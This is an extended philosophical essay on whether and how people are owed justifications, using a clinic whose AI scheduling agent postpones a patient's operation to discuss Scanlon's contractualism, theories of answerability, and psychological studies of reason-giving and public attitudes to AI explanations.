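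This is why the clinic owes Sam a justification. If he complains, the clinic can tell him that it took his reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's". A utilitarian clinic could tell him that the new schedule did the most good, which may be true, but on that view it is incidental that other patients' reasons outweighed his.

The difference matters when good overall results hide a pattern that is bad for some patients. Suppose the agent allocates slots very well overall but tends to postpone patients who live alone, because they are easier to reschedule. Even if the clinic had the best results in the country, it couldn't justify the pattern to those patients by telling them how well everyone else was doing. A contractualist can accept a procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, since patients have reason to want a workable system, but she has to be able to defend it to the people who do worst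 under it.

An act can be justifiable even if nobody justifies it, so this doesn't settle whether the clinic must return Sam's call. But Scanlon quotes a remark by Rawls that mutual respect requires people to address their reasons to those concerned "when called for".

### Patients who cannot assess a justification

Sam can judge whether the clinic's reasons are good, but some patients can't. In his 1998 book, Scanlon suggested that a trustee could object on behalf of a being that cannot assess a justification. The usual example is an animal. To decide whether a way of treating dogs is wrong, we would ask whether someone representing the dogs could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it. Utilitarians find this roundabout, since hurting a dog seems wrong because the dog suffers, not because of anything a trustee could say.

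Scanlon's other suggestion was that contractualism covers only part of morality, and he adopts this view in his recent paper. The morality he describes there applies only between rational beings. He says animal suffering also gives us moral reasons, but of a different kind, and he doesn't claim to have a theory of them.

That is harder to accept when the patient is human. Suikkanen includes the treatment of cognitively limited people among the standard objections to contractualism. Suppose a patient with advanced dementia is waiting for a hip operation. It would be strange to say that the clinic's treatment of her falls outside what people owe to each other. If we extend the idea of a trustee to her, her daughter could object to a rule that kept postponing patients who never complain, and the clinic could compare that objection with others. This seems to work as a method for finding acceptable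 rules, but it fits less well with Scanlon's explanation of why wrongdoing matters, because the patient can't offer or assess justifications, so the relation isn't mutual.

### Forst and Habermas on what more is required

In *The Right to Justification*, the political philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a right to adequate reasons for how others treat them, and that these reasons must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others, or simply assume that others share their values. Generality means that nobody affected may be left out. The clinic's managers would violate reciprocity if they let their own relatives jump the queue but nobody else's, or if they put members of their own church first on religious grounds that other patients could reasonably refuse to share.

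Scanlon's test would probably also condemn both rules, and he cites Forst's requirements as similar to his own. But Forst is more demanding about Sam's standing. A manager could apply Scanlon's test correctly in her office without thinking that Sam has any say. For Forst, Sam has the authority to demand reasons, and the manager has to recognise him as someone she must answer to.

Jürgen Habermas is more demanding about the process. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, and he insists that people need to hold real discussions to find out. The managers couldn't establish that their scheduling rules were acceptable just by imagining what patients would say. Patients would need a chance to question the rules and to raise burdens that the managers had overlooked. (The discussion would be about the rules,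 so the clinic wouldn't have to hold a meeting every time the agent moved an operation.)

In a real discussion, people can share things about their own lives that others would never guess. But confident patients may dominate, and a patient may refuse to agree out of stubbornness. Habermas responds by describing conditions for a fair discussion, such as that everyone can take part and nobody is coerced, but few meetings fully meet them. Scanlon's test avoids these problems by counting only reasonable objections, although someone then has to decide which objections are reasonable. Scanlon also doubts that theories of deliberation such as Habermas's provide a deeper foundation than his own, because he thinks they too depend in the end on claims about what reasons people have. He may be right, but discussion is no less useful for finding out what those reasons are.

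### Whether justifiability adds anything

A common objection is that Scanlon's test is redundant. Torturing someone for fun is wrong, and the obvious explanation is what torture does to the victim. The victim could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, but this seems to follow from the fact that torture is wrong, so it can't explain why torture is wrong. If we must know which acts are wrong before we can tell which principles people could reasonably reject, we can't use the test to find out which acts are wrong.

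Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" doesn't count as a reason for rejecting a principle. Sam can object to three weeks of pain, which is a fact about how a principle would affect his life. Whether the clinic wrongs him depends on how that objection compares with other people's. Scanlon adds that "reasonable" isn't itself a moral term. For example, a person who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports is unreasonable, but needn't be doing anything immoral.

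This reply is more convincing for Sam's case than for torture, where the comparison seems to tell us little we didn't already know. The clinic causes Sam pain by moving his operation, but this alone doesn't settle whether it wrongs him. It doesn't wrong him if the slot saves another patient's hand, but it does if the surgeon just wants to go home early, even though Sam's pain is the same in both cases. To explain the difference, we have to compare his objection with the reasons for moving the operation, as the test does.

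A version of the objection that is harder to answer concerns our reasons for acting. Critics say that even if wrong acts are unjustifiable, this gives us no reason to avoid them beyond whatever made them objectionable. Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that Scanlon could answer this objection by giving up the claim that wrongness itself provides a reason. Sam's pain would then be the clinic's reason not to move him for the surgeon's convenience, and calling the act wrong would add nothing. *Can Scanlon Avoid Redundancy by Passing the Buck?* sets out this proposal but questions whether it saves the appeal to reasonable rejection from being redundant.

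Perhaps the value of living with others on justifiable terms gives us a reason to accept moral standards as a whole, without also counting as an extra reason in each decision. The proposal could then keep Scanlon's idea that this value explains why we should care about wrongness, which it may otherwise seem to give up.

Scanlon himself raises another difficulty, that his explanations can be less clear than what they explain. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but it isn't obvious how everyone's reasons for wanting to keep their organs compare with their reasons for wanting to receive one when they need it. He responds by asking what a better explanation would be. We could say that Grey simply has a right to his organ, but White might fairly ask why he should accept that when his life depends on getting the organ.

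### Systems that simulate the objections

Scanlon's test doesn't require anyone's actual agreement, so an AI system might be able to apply something like it without speaking to the people affected. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems aim at the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions, and approximate them when working out the ideal would take too many resources. For a new and important question, this could mean bringing people together to negotiate. In other cases the system could simulate the negotiation with a model of each person's interests, or follow a rule from an earlier negotiation. Under this proposal, the system should choose the method with the highest expected benefit, net of the resources it uses.

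Their ideal is mutual benefit rather than reasonable rejection, although they say much of their account would work with a different standard. In their formal version, the best arrangement has the highest product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other 1, it is 9, although the sum is the same. Sam gains nothing from this postponement, so to show that he benefits, the clinic would have to point to the whole scheduling system, which would also give him priority in an emergency.

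Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting language models to reason in different ways about 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it can't contact. The usual rule gave the right answer in the easy half of the cases, but in the hard half everyone would benefit if the agent broke it. Models that relied on rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both, but they produced the most text, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. Models that first chose between the two methods, based on the stakes and on how unusual the case was, fell in between.

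The researchers wrote the right answers themselves by working out what would benefit everyone in each case, without asking real collaborators about real files. The scores therefore show that models can follow this kind of reasoning when told to, but not that they can predict what real people would accept. If a simulation captured everyone's reasons correctly, a follower of Scanlon could accept its verdict, but Habermas still could not treat it as a substitute for discussion.

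*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon's original test. In its framework, each argument for or against an action represents one person's reason, with a number for how much is at stake for that person. The system discards reasons that fall below a threshold and compares the rest. In the paper's example, a household agent must decide whether to tell one member of the household that another has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's interest in privacy scores 3 and the other person's interest in making informed choices scores 2, so the agent keeps the secret.

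The framework never adds people's scores together. If the risk to the hand scored 8 and a day's wait scored 2, the patient with the injured hand would take priority over thirty people, or three thousand. But Scanlon has since abandoned this strict comparison, which would also give no reason to save five swimmers rather than one.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the scores relate to reasonable rejection is only informal. They expect that designers would usually set the scores, or that the system would infer them. The framework produces its verdict in one step, with no exchange of reasons. If the clinic used it and the designers had scored Sam's pain too low, he would have no chance to tell them before he received the message about his new date.

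## Answerability: the person affected is owed an actual answer

Suppose the designers had scored Sam's pain correctly, and the clinic's system had accounted for every objection he could have raised. The system would then have treated him fairly, but nobody would have told him anything. According to theories of answerability, the clinic may still owe him an answer.

Thomas Nagel came close to this idea in "War and Massacre" (1972), an essay on the moral limits of warfare, where he suggested that what we do to a person should be something we could say to that person. The clinic seems to pass this test, since a manager could tell Sam to his face that another patient may lose the use of a hand. But Nagel's test, like Scanlon's, covers only what someone could say, not when anyone has to say it.

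### Being open to the question

Smith's test of moral responsibility is whether others could intelligibly ask a person to justify something. Smith applies this test even to what people forget or fail to notice, since this usually reflects what they think matters. If a nurse forgets to pass on a message from Sam, he can ask her to justify that even though she never decided to forget. Smith also thinks blame always carries at least an implicit demand for justification, so when Sam blames the nurse, he is partly asking her to justify forgetting the message.

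This makes answerability central to morality, but it doesn't show that anyone owes Sam an answer. Smith says only that a responsible person is open to the demand "in principle", and she notes that nobody may be in a position to make it. A hermit who despises his dead brother could be answerable for his contempt in her sense, even if no one alive has the right to question him. To show that the clinic must return Sam's call, we need a further claim about what Sam is entitled to.

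In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker uses the word more narrowly. He thinks answerability is one of three types of responsibility, each requiring different capacities. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement, and accountability her regard for others. He developed the theory to make sense of people with conditions such as dementia, depression and psychopathy, who seem responsible in some ways but not in others.

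Smith and Shoemaker disagree about whether ordinary moral criticism involves different types of responsibility. Shoemaker describes a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favourite flowers and she keeps dropping hints. Martha is disappointed but says nothing. In a second story, she discovers that George has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that Martha might also have lost her temper over the carnations, without any change in George or what he did. Smith thinks George is answerable in both stories, but for something much worse in the second.

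Smith's reply seems right about George, but Shoemaker's distinction is still useful in Sam's case. When Sam asks why the clinic moved his operation, he may doubt its judgement, or he may suspect that nobody there gave him a thought. An inspector could assess the clinic's judgement at least as well as Sam could, but a report to an inspector seems less likely to resolve his suspicion that the clinic has no regard for him.

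### The authority to demand an answer

Stephen Darwall gives an account of the entitlement that is missing from Smith's view. A consultant might tell the clinic's manager that patients complain less if they get explanations. This gives her a reason to ring Sam, but anyone could have pointed it out, and she can weigh it against other uses of her time. When Sam tells her that she moved his operation and must say why, he is instead addressing a demand to her, which presupposes that he has the authority to make it. Darwall calls such demands second-personal because they depend on a relation between the person making them and the person receiving them.

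For Darwall, people have this authority as equals, not through rank. Sam has it even though he is neither the manager's employer nor her regulator, and the clinic could make the same kind of demand on him. If he didn't turn up on the day and left a surgeon with nothing to do, the manager could ask him why.

A person can presuppose authority he doesn't have, as the bullies who worry Gardner do when they demand that someone account for herself. So Darwall explains what Sam's demand would need to be legitimate, but not whether it is. Dishaw (2024), in *Moral Understanding Between You and Me*, also leaves that question open. He assumes only that people sometimes owe one another a justification, for example because one has power over the other, and asks what they must do to provide it.

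### Delivering the reasons

Dishaw gives two arguments against what he calls the Delivery Model, the obvious answer that the manager has to give Sam the reasons why the decision was right.

Suppose your friend pulls out of a camping trip you were planning together. Before he contacts you, a well-informed acquaintance tells you that he was right to pull out, because he has many other commitments and is afraid of bears. You now have all the reasons, but you could still reasonably expect to hear them from your friend. Dishaw thinks your friend makes a moral mistake if he never mentions the trip because he knows the acquaintance has spoken to you. By contrast, if your friend had borrowed a book from you and the acquaintance had returned it for him, he would have nothing left to do. If a justification were just information, it shouldn't matter who delivered it either.

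The other problem with the Delivery Model is that it leaves out how the listener responds. Suppose your friend does ring you himself, and you reply that he knew about his other commitments when he agreed to come. On the Delivery Model, he can ignore your reply as long as the reasons he gave were correct. But if he doesn't care whether you accept his reasons, it is unclear why he is trying to justify himself to you. Dishaw thinks people justify themselves to one another because they take one another's objections seriously.

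Whether a justification must come from the person responsible may depend partly on friendship. You would want to hear from your friend even if he had nothing to justify, because his silence might mean that he doesn't value your company. But if a stranger blocked your drive while he helped an injured cyclist, and your neighbour told you why, you might be satisfied. So it is less clear that the person responsible must give the justification himself when the two people hardly know each other. Sam's relationship with the clinic is somewhere in between, since he has trusted it with his knee.

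Dishaw allows people to use intermediaries, provided they are only a means of communication. The manager could therefore ask the receptionist to ring Sam on the clinic's behalf. But if an independent surgeon looked at the case and told Sam that the clinic was right, the clinic would still owe him its own justification.

### Aiming at a shared understanding

A defender of the Delivery Model could add that the reasons must come from the person responsible, in response to the other person's demand. Dishaw calls this the moral address view and bases it on Darwall's work. It explains why the acquaintance can't stand in for your friend. But the manager would satisfy it even if she read Sam the reasons "for the record" and added that she didn't care what he thought of them, or hung up before he could reply. Dishaw thinks this would be a defective way of justifying herself. Darwall might respond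 that such a manager wouldn't be treating Sam as an equal, in which case the objection defeats only a crude version of his view.

If the manager had to aim for Sam to know why the decision was right, she couldn't be indifferent to what he believes. But people can acquire knowledge by trusting someone. Dishaw imagines that you told him something in confidence and he told a mutual friend. When you confront him, he says the friend had a right to know. You aren't convinced, so he asks you to take his word for it. If he is trustworthy, you might come to know why he was justified, but he has stopped justifying himself and is asking you to let the matter drop.

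In this case you lack understanding, and even knowing why isn't enough for that. Dishaw shows this with Jared, whose friend Maya tells him that the International Monetary Fund was wrong to make Madagascar pay its external debt, because of the burden on the population. Jared takes her word for it, so he knows why it was wrong, but it makes no sense to him because he thinks people who borrow money have to pay it back.

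Dishaw himself proposes that people who justify themselves aim for a shared moral understanding. Both people must understand the reasons and acknowledge to each other that they do. He borrows an example from Charles Taylor, in which two strangers are travelling together in stifling heat. Each knows that the other is hot. When one says, "Whew, it's hot," she tells the other nothing new, but they now openly share the knowledge that it is hot. In the same way, Sam and the manager would share an understanding if they openly agreed that the danger to the other patient's hand justified making Sam wait.

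Dishaw uses Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower* to illustrate the difference between sharing an understanding and merely having the same one. Fifteen-year-old Lauren warns her neighbours that their walled community won't last. Her father tells her to stop scaring people, and she tries to make him understand why she did it. He might say he can see why she thought the warnings were a good idea, but that there is no danger. That would disappoint her, but Dishaw thinks something would also be missing if her father came to agree with her completely and was too stubborn to admit it.

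On Dishaw's view, the clinic owes Sam only an honest attempt to reach a shared understanding, so it can do its duty even if the attempt fails. This makes the requirement less demanding than it may seem for a phone call about a knee. If Sam saw the point about the hand but hung up without saying so, it would be strange to conclude that the clinic had failed him.

Dishaw also limits how long the attempt must go on. Suppose you arrive five minutes late because you stopped to help someone in a traffic accident, and the person you are meeting refuses to accept this as a justification. You owed him the reason, but you don't have to keep arguing. Dishaw explains this by treating the right to a justification as a cluster of rights. The other person loses the right to have you reason with him by being unreasonable, but he keeps the right to hear your reasons. Someone can also give up part of the cluster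 voluntarily, as Sam would if he told the manager that she needn't go into it.

People lose this right only by unreasonably rejecting an actual attempt to reason with them. The clinic couldn't skip the conversation just because Sam had been difficult last year or was already furious when he rang. If he reasonably thinks the clinic gave his pain too little weight, it should keep discussing it with him. This might take a lot of staff time at a clinic that moves hundreds of operations a month. Dishaw's main examples involve people who already know each other, and they give little guidance on how much time an organisation must spend.

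Dishaw applies the same idea to apologies. In 2020 the American football player Drew Brees criticised players who knelt during the national anthem to protest against racial injustice, and he apologised within a day. The commentator Michael Wilbon accepted that the apology was sincere but was still angry. Brees had upset people by questioning the patriotism of Black Americans, many of whose fathers and uncles had fought for the country, and his apology didn't address this. Dishaw concludes that a person who apologises should try to understand the other person's reasons for objecting. If the clinic ignored Sam's call for a week and then apologised for the pain in his knee, it would make a similar mistake, because he is upset that nobody rang him back.

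### Answering for harm without fault

Smith and Shoemaker both hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which makes it hard to find anyone answerable for Sam's new date. Kiener drops this requirement in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it (the causation clause) and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require the person to have done anything wrong.

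His main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver is driving carefully but, through bad luck, runs over a child. He caused the child's death, and like everyone who drives, he had an obligation to guard against accidents. He is therefore answerable, even though he met that obligation. The child's parents can demand that he explain what happened from his side, say what precautions he took, and assure them he meant no harm. If everyone already knows he wasn't at fault, he can answer briefly, perhaps saying only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

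Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay compensation or even face punishment no matter how careful she was. The driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to give the parents an answer.

To support this, Kiener draws on Gardner's claim that if you fail to do what you have reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. Kiener extends this to the lorry driver, who did everything he should have done but still didn't achieve what his precautions were for.

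Now that the child is dead, the next best thing the driver can do is answer the parents. By answering them, he recognises that the accident has created a moral relationship between them, and that they are entitled to ask something of him after suffering so much more than he has. He clearly shouldn't shrug the accident off as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, which would be callous and hurt the parents further. Kiener doesn't claim that the case proves his view, but he thinks his view best explains what the driver ought to do.

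Shoemaker says explicitly that the driver is not answerable. According to Kiener, Shoemaker thinks harm reflects a person's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something. The driver has no reason he could endorse for hitting a child. And since he drove carefully, there is nothing he should do differently next time.

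Part of this disagreement may be about words. The driver's choice of speed reflects his judgement, so Shoemaker could let the parents ask him about his driving while denying that he is answerable for the death. Kiener defines answering as giving justifying reasons, but he allows that it may sometimes mean only acknowledging responsibility or apologising, which is much less. The driver does seem to owe the parents some response. It would be callous of him to shrug off the accident, but that doesn't show that he owes them reasons rather than sympathy or help.

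The clinic arguably meets both of Kiener's conditions. It caused Sam three more weeks of pain, and clinics are obliged to protect their patients from prolonged pain. If so, it would be answerable to him even if nobody there had thought about him. Kiener uses his account to argue that many people are answerable when an AI system causes harm. Sam's case is also easier than the driver's in one respect, because someone could give him a good reason for the harm.

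### When there are no reasons to give

Shoemaker also argues that answerability should stay narrow because there is no point in demanding reasons from someone who has none. He describes a serial killer's mother who considers her son worthless but can't stop caring about him. He thinks she is responsible for her care, because it reflects something about who she is, but not answerable for it, because she has no reasons for it.

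Smith replies that the mother probably does have reasons, which lie in the life she and her son have shared. A woman who had given him up for adoption at birth and never seen him again presumably wouldn't feel the same way. But Smith admits she can't prove this. In *Answerability Without Answers*, Graham Hubbs defends her view with a reply that works even if the mother has no reasons.

Hubbs points out that people ask "why?" to get information, but also to get the other person to either defend what she did or disavow it. A petty thief who is asked why he stole something may say that he just felt like it. This doesn't justify the theft, but he is still answerable for it, because he accepts that the question is fair and can admit that he was wrong. The mother can likewise admit that her care is unjustified, even if she can't stop caring. A puppy that destroys a sofa isn't answerable, because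 it makes no sense to ask a puppy to justify itself.

Someone might object that the thief could have acted differently, whereas the mother can't help caring. Hubbs responds that this begs the question, since Smith was trying to explain how people can be responsible for attitudes they don't control.

If Hubbs is right, a clinic without a good reason can still answer Sam properly. Suppose the agent had given his slot to someone whose operation could easily have waited. The clinic could admit that the change was indefensible and give him the slot back. That answer won't work when the decision is right but nobody at the clinic can say why. The clinic can't yet defend the decision, but it shouldn't disavow it, because the other patient may lose the use of her hand. Someone would have to go through the records to find out what justifies the change.

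Hubbs also discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned it. If we ask why he is pumping poison into the house, he can reject the question, because he didn't know that he was. But we may still be able to ask him to justify his ignorance. Similarly, the clinic's manager can say that she didn't know about Sam's operation until he rang, but Sam can then ask why she lets an agent postpone operations without anyone knowing.

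### Whether answering is about reasons at all

Smith, Shoemaker and Hubbs all assume that asking someone to answer for an action means asking about her reasons. O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, argues that this is often a mistake, because many such questions concern practical standards, meaning what a person has to do to carry out the action she intends. To make tea, for example, you have to boil the water. Unlike reasons, which count for or against an action and can outweigh one another, practical standards don't compete. Someone making tea doesn't weigh boiling the water against fetching the teapot.

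In one of O'Brien's examples, Sorin says he is taking the number 78 bus to town. The 78 and the 550 arrive together, and he starts to board the 550. Sada asks, "Don't you need to get on the 78?" She is pointing out that he is about to fail at what he set out to do, not asking whether he has good reason to go to town.

In another example, Sally is typing late at night and tells a friend that she has to make a syllabus for a class the next morning. The friend asks whether that takes days, and Sally says she has an old one she can rework. The friend has challenged Sally and she has answered, but neither has mentioned a reason for making a syllabus.

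The friend might then ask whether sleep isn't more important, which sounds like a question about reasons. But Sally could reply that she has no choice, because she is the instructor. O'Brien thinks Sally would mean that, given her role, she shouldn't be weighing up whether to make the syllabus, not that her role is a weighty reason to make it. A mother asked why she spends her money on feeding her child and not on a holiday might answer the same way. Although O'Brien concedes that Sally could also give ordinary reasons, such as the embarrassment of turning up without a syllabus, she concludes that reasons aren't fundamental to answerability and suggests, more tentatively, that practical standards are.

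This conflicts less with the other views than it may seem to, because O'Brien is describing a basic kind of answerability for intentional actions, which she says isn't a form of moral responsibility. A person can be answerable in her sense for choosing a clumsy way to remove glue. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith also extends answerability beyond morality, but she still takes answering to mean giving one's justifying reasons.

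Some of Sam's questions do concern practical standards. He might ask whether the clinic should have checked that he could manage the new date, and the manager could answer by describing the clinic's steps for rescheduling an operation. But suppose he accepts that the clinic followed every step correctly and still asks, "Why me?" The manager could reply, as Sally does, that this is a hospital and it treats the most urgent patients first. Sam can then fairly ask why the other patient's need was more urgent than his, and the manager would have to tell him about the hand.

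## What giving reasons does between people: the experimental evidence

After the manager tells Sam about the other patient's hand, Sam may feel better, or he may still think the clinic has treated him badly. Psychologists have studied how people respond to reasons and how having to give them affects people. Their experiments can show that people want reasons and are affected by them, but not that anyone owes Sam one, which is a moral question. They can still test some of the factual claims that the competing views rely on, such as the claim that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves.

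### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade, rather than to help a person find out what is true or decide what to do. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which leaves them vulnerable to misinformation. Listeners who can assess arguments don't have to take everything on trust, so a speaker who gives arguments may convince people who don't trust her. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber give equal weight to justification, and suggest that people offer reasons for their actions partly to protect their reputations.

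The hypothesis predicts that people will mostly look for arguments on their own side, and they do. It also predicts that they will reason better in discussion than alone. The usual illustration is a puzzle with four cards, showing E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, but most small groups do, apparently because people recognise the right argument when someone else makes it.

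*Why Do Humans Reason?* also predicts that people who look for reasons before deciding will tend to favour decisions that are easy to justify, even if other decisions would be better. For example, a clerk who expected complaints might schedule every operation in the order of booking because "first come, first served" is easy to defend, and the patient with the injured hand would then have to wait.

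The main criticism is that people now also use reasoning to plan and to think through consequences on their own, even if it evolved for argument. The success of groups is compatible with this, since discussion would help correct mistakes whatever reasoning originally evolved for. But if Mercier and Sperber are even partly right, Sam has some cause for suspicion. The manager is probably good at finding a defence for whatever the agent did, so Sam doesn't learn much from her having one.

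### Verdicts that people cannot defend

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. Much of the evidence people cite for this comes from an interview study reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). Moral dumbfounding is their term for maintaining a moral judgment without being able to support it.

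*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes a study in which University of Virginia students heard three stories and received two odd requests. In one story, a man must steal to save his wife's life, and the researchers expected students to weigh the considerations calmly. The other two stories were about incest and cannibalism. The requests were to drink juice after someone had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away one's soul. The researchers expected those two stories and both requests to provoke strong reactions that students couldn't explain.

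In the incest story, which became famous, an adult brother and sister have sex once, by mutual consent. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When students said this was wrong, the experimenter argued against each reason they gave. If they mentioned birth defects, for example, he could point to the contraception. At first 20 per cent said the siblings had done nothing wrong, and this rose to only 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others finally said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

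This study is limited evidence for such a broad claim. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just wrong?* that it was the only evidence for almost two decades, had 30 participants, and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

The students may also have had better reasons than the experimenter allowed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people tend not to believe the siblings' act was harmless. If a student said it would damage the siblings' relationship, the experimenter would have replied that it hadn't, and the student might have thought it rude to keep insisting. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, but the experimenter treated harm as the only thing that mattered. The researchers showed that they could manoeuvre participants into appearing dumbfounded, and that the participants later took it back. Once they allowed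 for what people believed about harm and moral norms, their estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

People can accept that nobody was harmed and still object to the risk. We blame drunk drivers who get home safely, and Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people condemn the siblings on similar grounds. In their first experiment, which changed the siblings to cousins, participants who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more wrong (a correlation of 0.64). But in the next experiment, disgust predicted the verdicts on the cousins better (0.80) than perceived risk did (0.61), so the correlations can't show that risk rather than disgust explains the verdicts. In the last experiment, drawing people's attention to what could have gone wrong made their judgments harsher, which suggests that at least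 some of them were responding to a reason.

McHugh and colleagues think dumbfounding is real, though less common than Haidt suggested. They argue that Royzman's method wrongly excluded many participants who were dumbfounded, and they used a stricter measure with people in China and India and with a sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. After reading a defence of an act, participants could say that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. About half of the 42 Chinese students who judged four scenarios, and about half of the 181 Indian participants, chose the last answer at least once. In India, 26 per cent chose it for a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, compared with 18 per cent for incest. This counts against the idea that dumbfounding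 happens only with disgusting acts. However, anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it, so some people may have said they couldn't think of one to save effort.

It is hard to tell how often people really have no reason for a moral verdict. They may be responding to a consideration they can't put into words, as Huck Finn does, or they may give a good reason that the questioner refuses to accept. The clinic could easily dumbfound Sam the second way. If the manager answered every complaint about his pain by repeating that the delay would do no lasting damage, Sam would soon run out of things to say, although his objection would be just as good as before.

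### Expecting to explain oneself

The quality-control argument for giving Sam reasons assumes that people take more care over decisions they expect to defend. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, and found that this holds only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and cares more about how people reached the decision than about the result.

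Under other conditions, having to explain oneself can make no difference or do harm. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards its view, which saves them the trouble of thinking. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Even those who try harder can make worse judgments, for instance by giving weight to irrelevant details that a less conscientious person would have ignored.

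Sam isn't an ideal audience by these standards. The staff know that he wants his old date back, and he rings only after the decision. An inspector who didn't reveal her own views would probably do more to improve the clinic's decisions. Nobody at the clinic decided to move Sam, so the prospect of his call could have influenced only the people who bought the agent or set its priorities. They may well have chosen those priorities more carefully if they knew beforehand that they would have to defend them.

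Lerner and Tetlock also found that the audience needs a legitimate reason to ask, because people who regard a demand for reasons as intrusive may resent it and stop trying. This fits Gardner's wariness about such demands, though the staff have little excuse for resenting questions from a patient who has to wait in pain.

### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment on how people respond to uninformative reasons. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. She gave some people no reason, told others she was in a rush, and told others she needed to use the machine "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a photocopier.

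If the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, the empty reason worked as well as the real one:

| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that people respond mindlessly when little is at stake, but think about what they hear when the favour would inconvenience them more. Valerie Folkes questioned the first claim in a partial replication in 1985. She found that even for small favours, people were less willing to give way when the person asking simply didn't want to wait than when her reason was beyond her control, so they seem to take in some of what they hear. The original percentages are also rough, because only about 120 people were spread over the six conditions.

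Three more weeks of pain is a large favour to ask, so if the receptionist told Sam that the clinic had moved his operation "because we had to change the schedule", he would probably notice that this was hardly a reason. But even if he was in a hurry and the answer satisfied him, it would be odd to conclude that the clinic had given him everything he was entitled to. Langer's experiment measured only whether a reason satisfied people, not whether it was good enough.

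Young children respond to the form of a reason as well as its content. Mercier, Bernard and Clément (2014) had preschoolers choose between two speakers who contradicted each other. Even three-year-olds preferred a speaker with a strong argument to one with a circular argument. But four- and five-year-olds, unlike three-year-olds and adults, also preferred a circular argument to none at all. The researchers suggest that the older children may have taken the circular argument as a sign that the speaker was dominant.

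Children give reasons as well as judging them. Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2018) asked pairs of three- and five-year-olds to identify and punish someone who had broken a rule. When the offence was putting a yellow toy in a green box, the children mostly justified the punishment by stating the rule. When it was stealing, they mostly just said that he stole. They apparently assumed that their partner already knew stealing was wrong, so they gave only the part of the reason that their partner might not know. The manager does the same when she tells Sam that the other patient may lose the use of her hand, and doesn't add that this would be bad. The study somewhat supports Dishaw's idea that people who justify themselves aim for a shared understanding, although it doesn't show that they are obliged to.

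### What the public wants from AI systems

Much of the research on AI asks people what they want before any system has made a decision about them. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total. They described uses of AI, ranging from reviewing parole to organising photographs, and asked how important it was that people could understand how the system reached its decisions, even if it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was about 3.7 in representative samples from both the United States and Britain. In the first study, ratings were highest for parole and lowest for photographs. It made no significant difference whether the system made the decision itself or only advised a person.

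People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high, and also when the system was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. Sam's case has both features. Scarcity mattered even when the researchers varied it separately from the stakes. Nussberger and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people want explanations of how others share out resources so that they can check whether the procedure was fair.

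When people had to choose, however, they preferred accuracy on average. The researchers gave them a slider with a completely accurate but inexplicable system at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. People moved it slightly further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. So the conditions that made explanations seem most important also made people most willing to give them up, though these effects were very small in a large representative sample.

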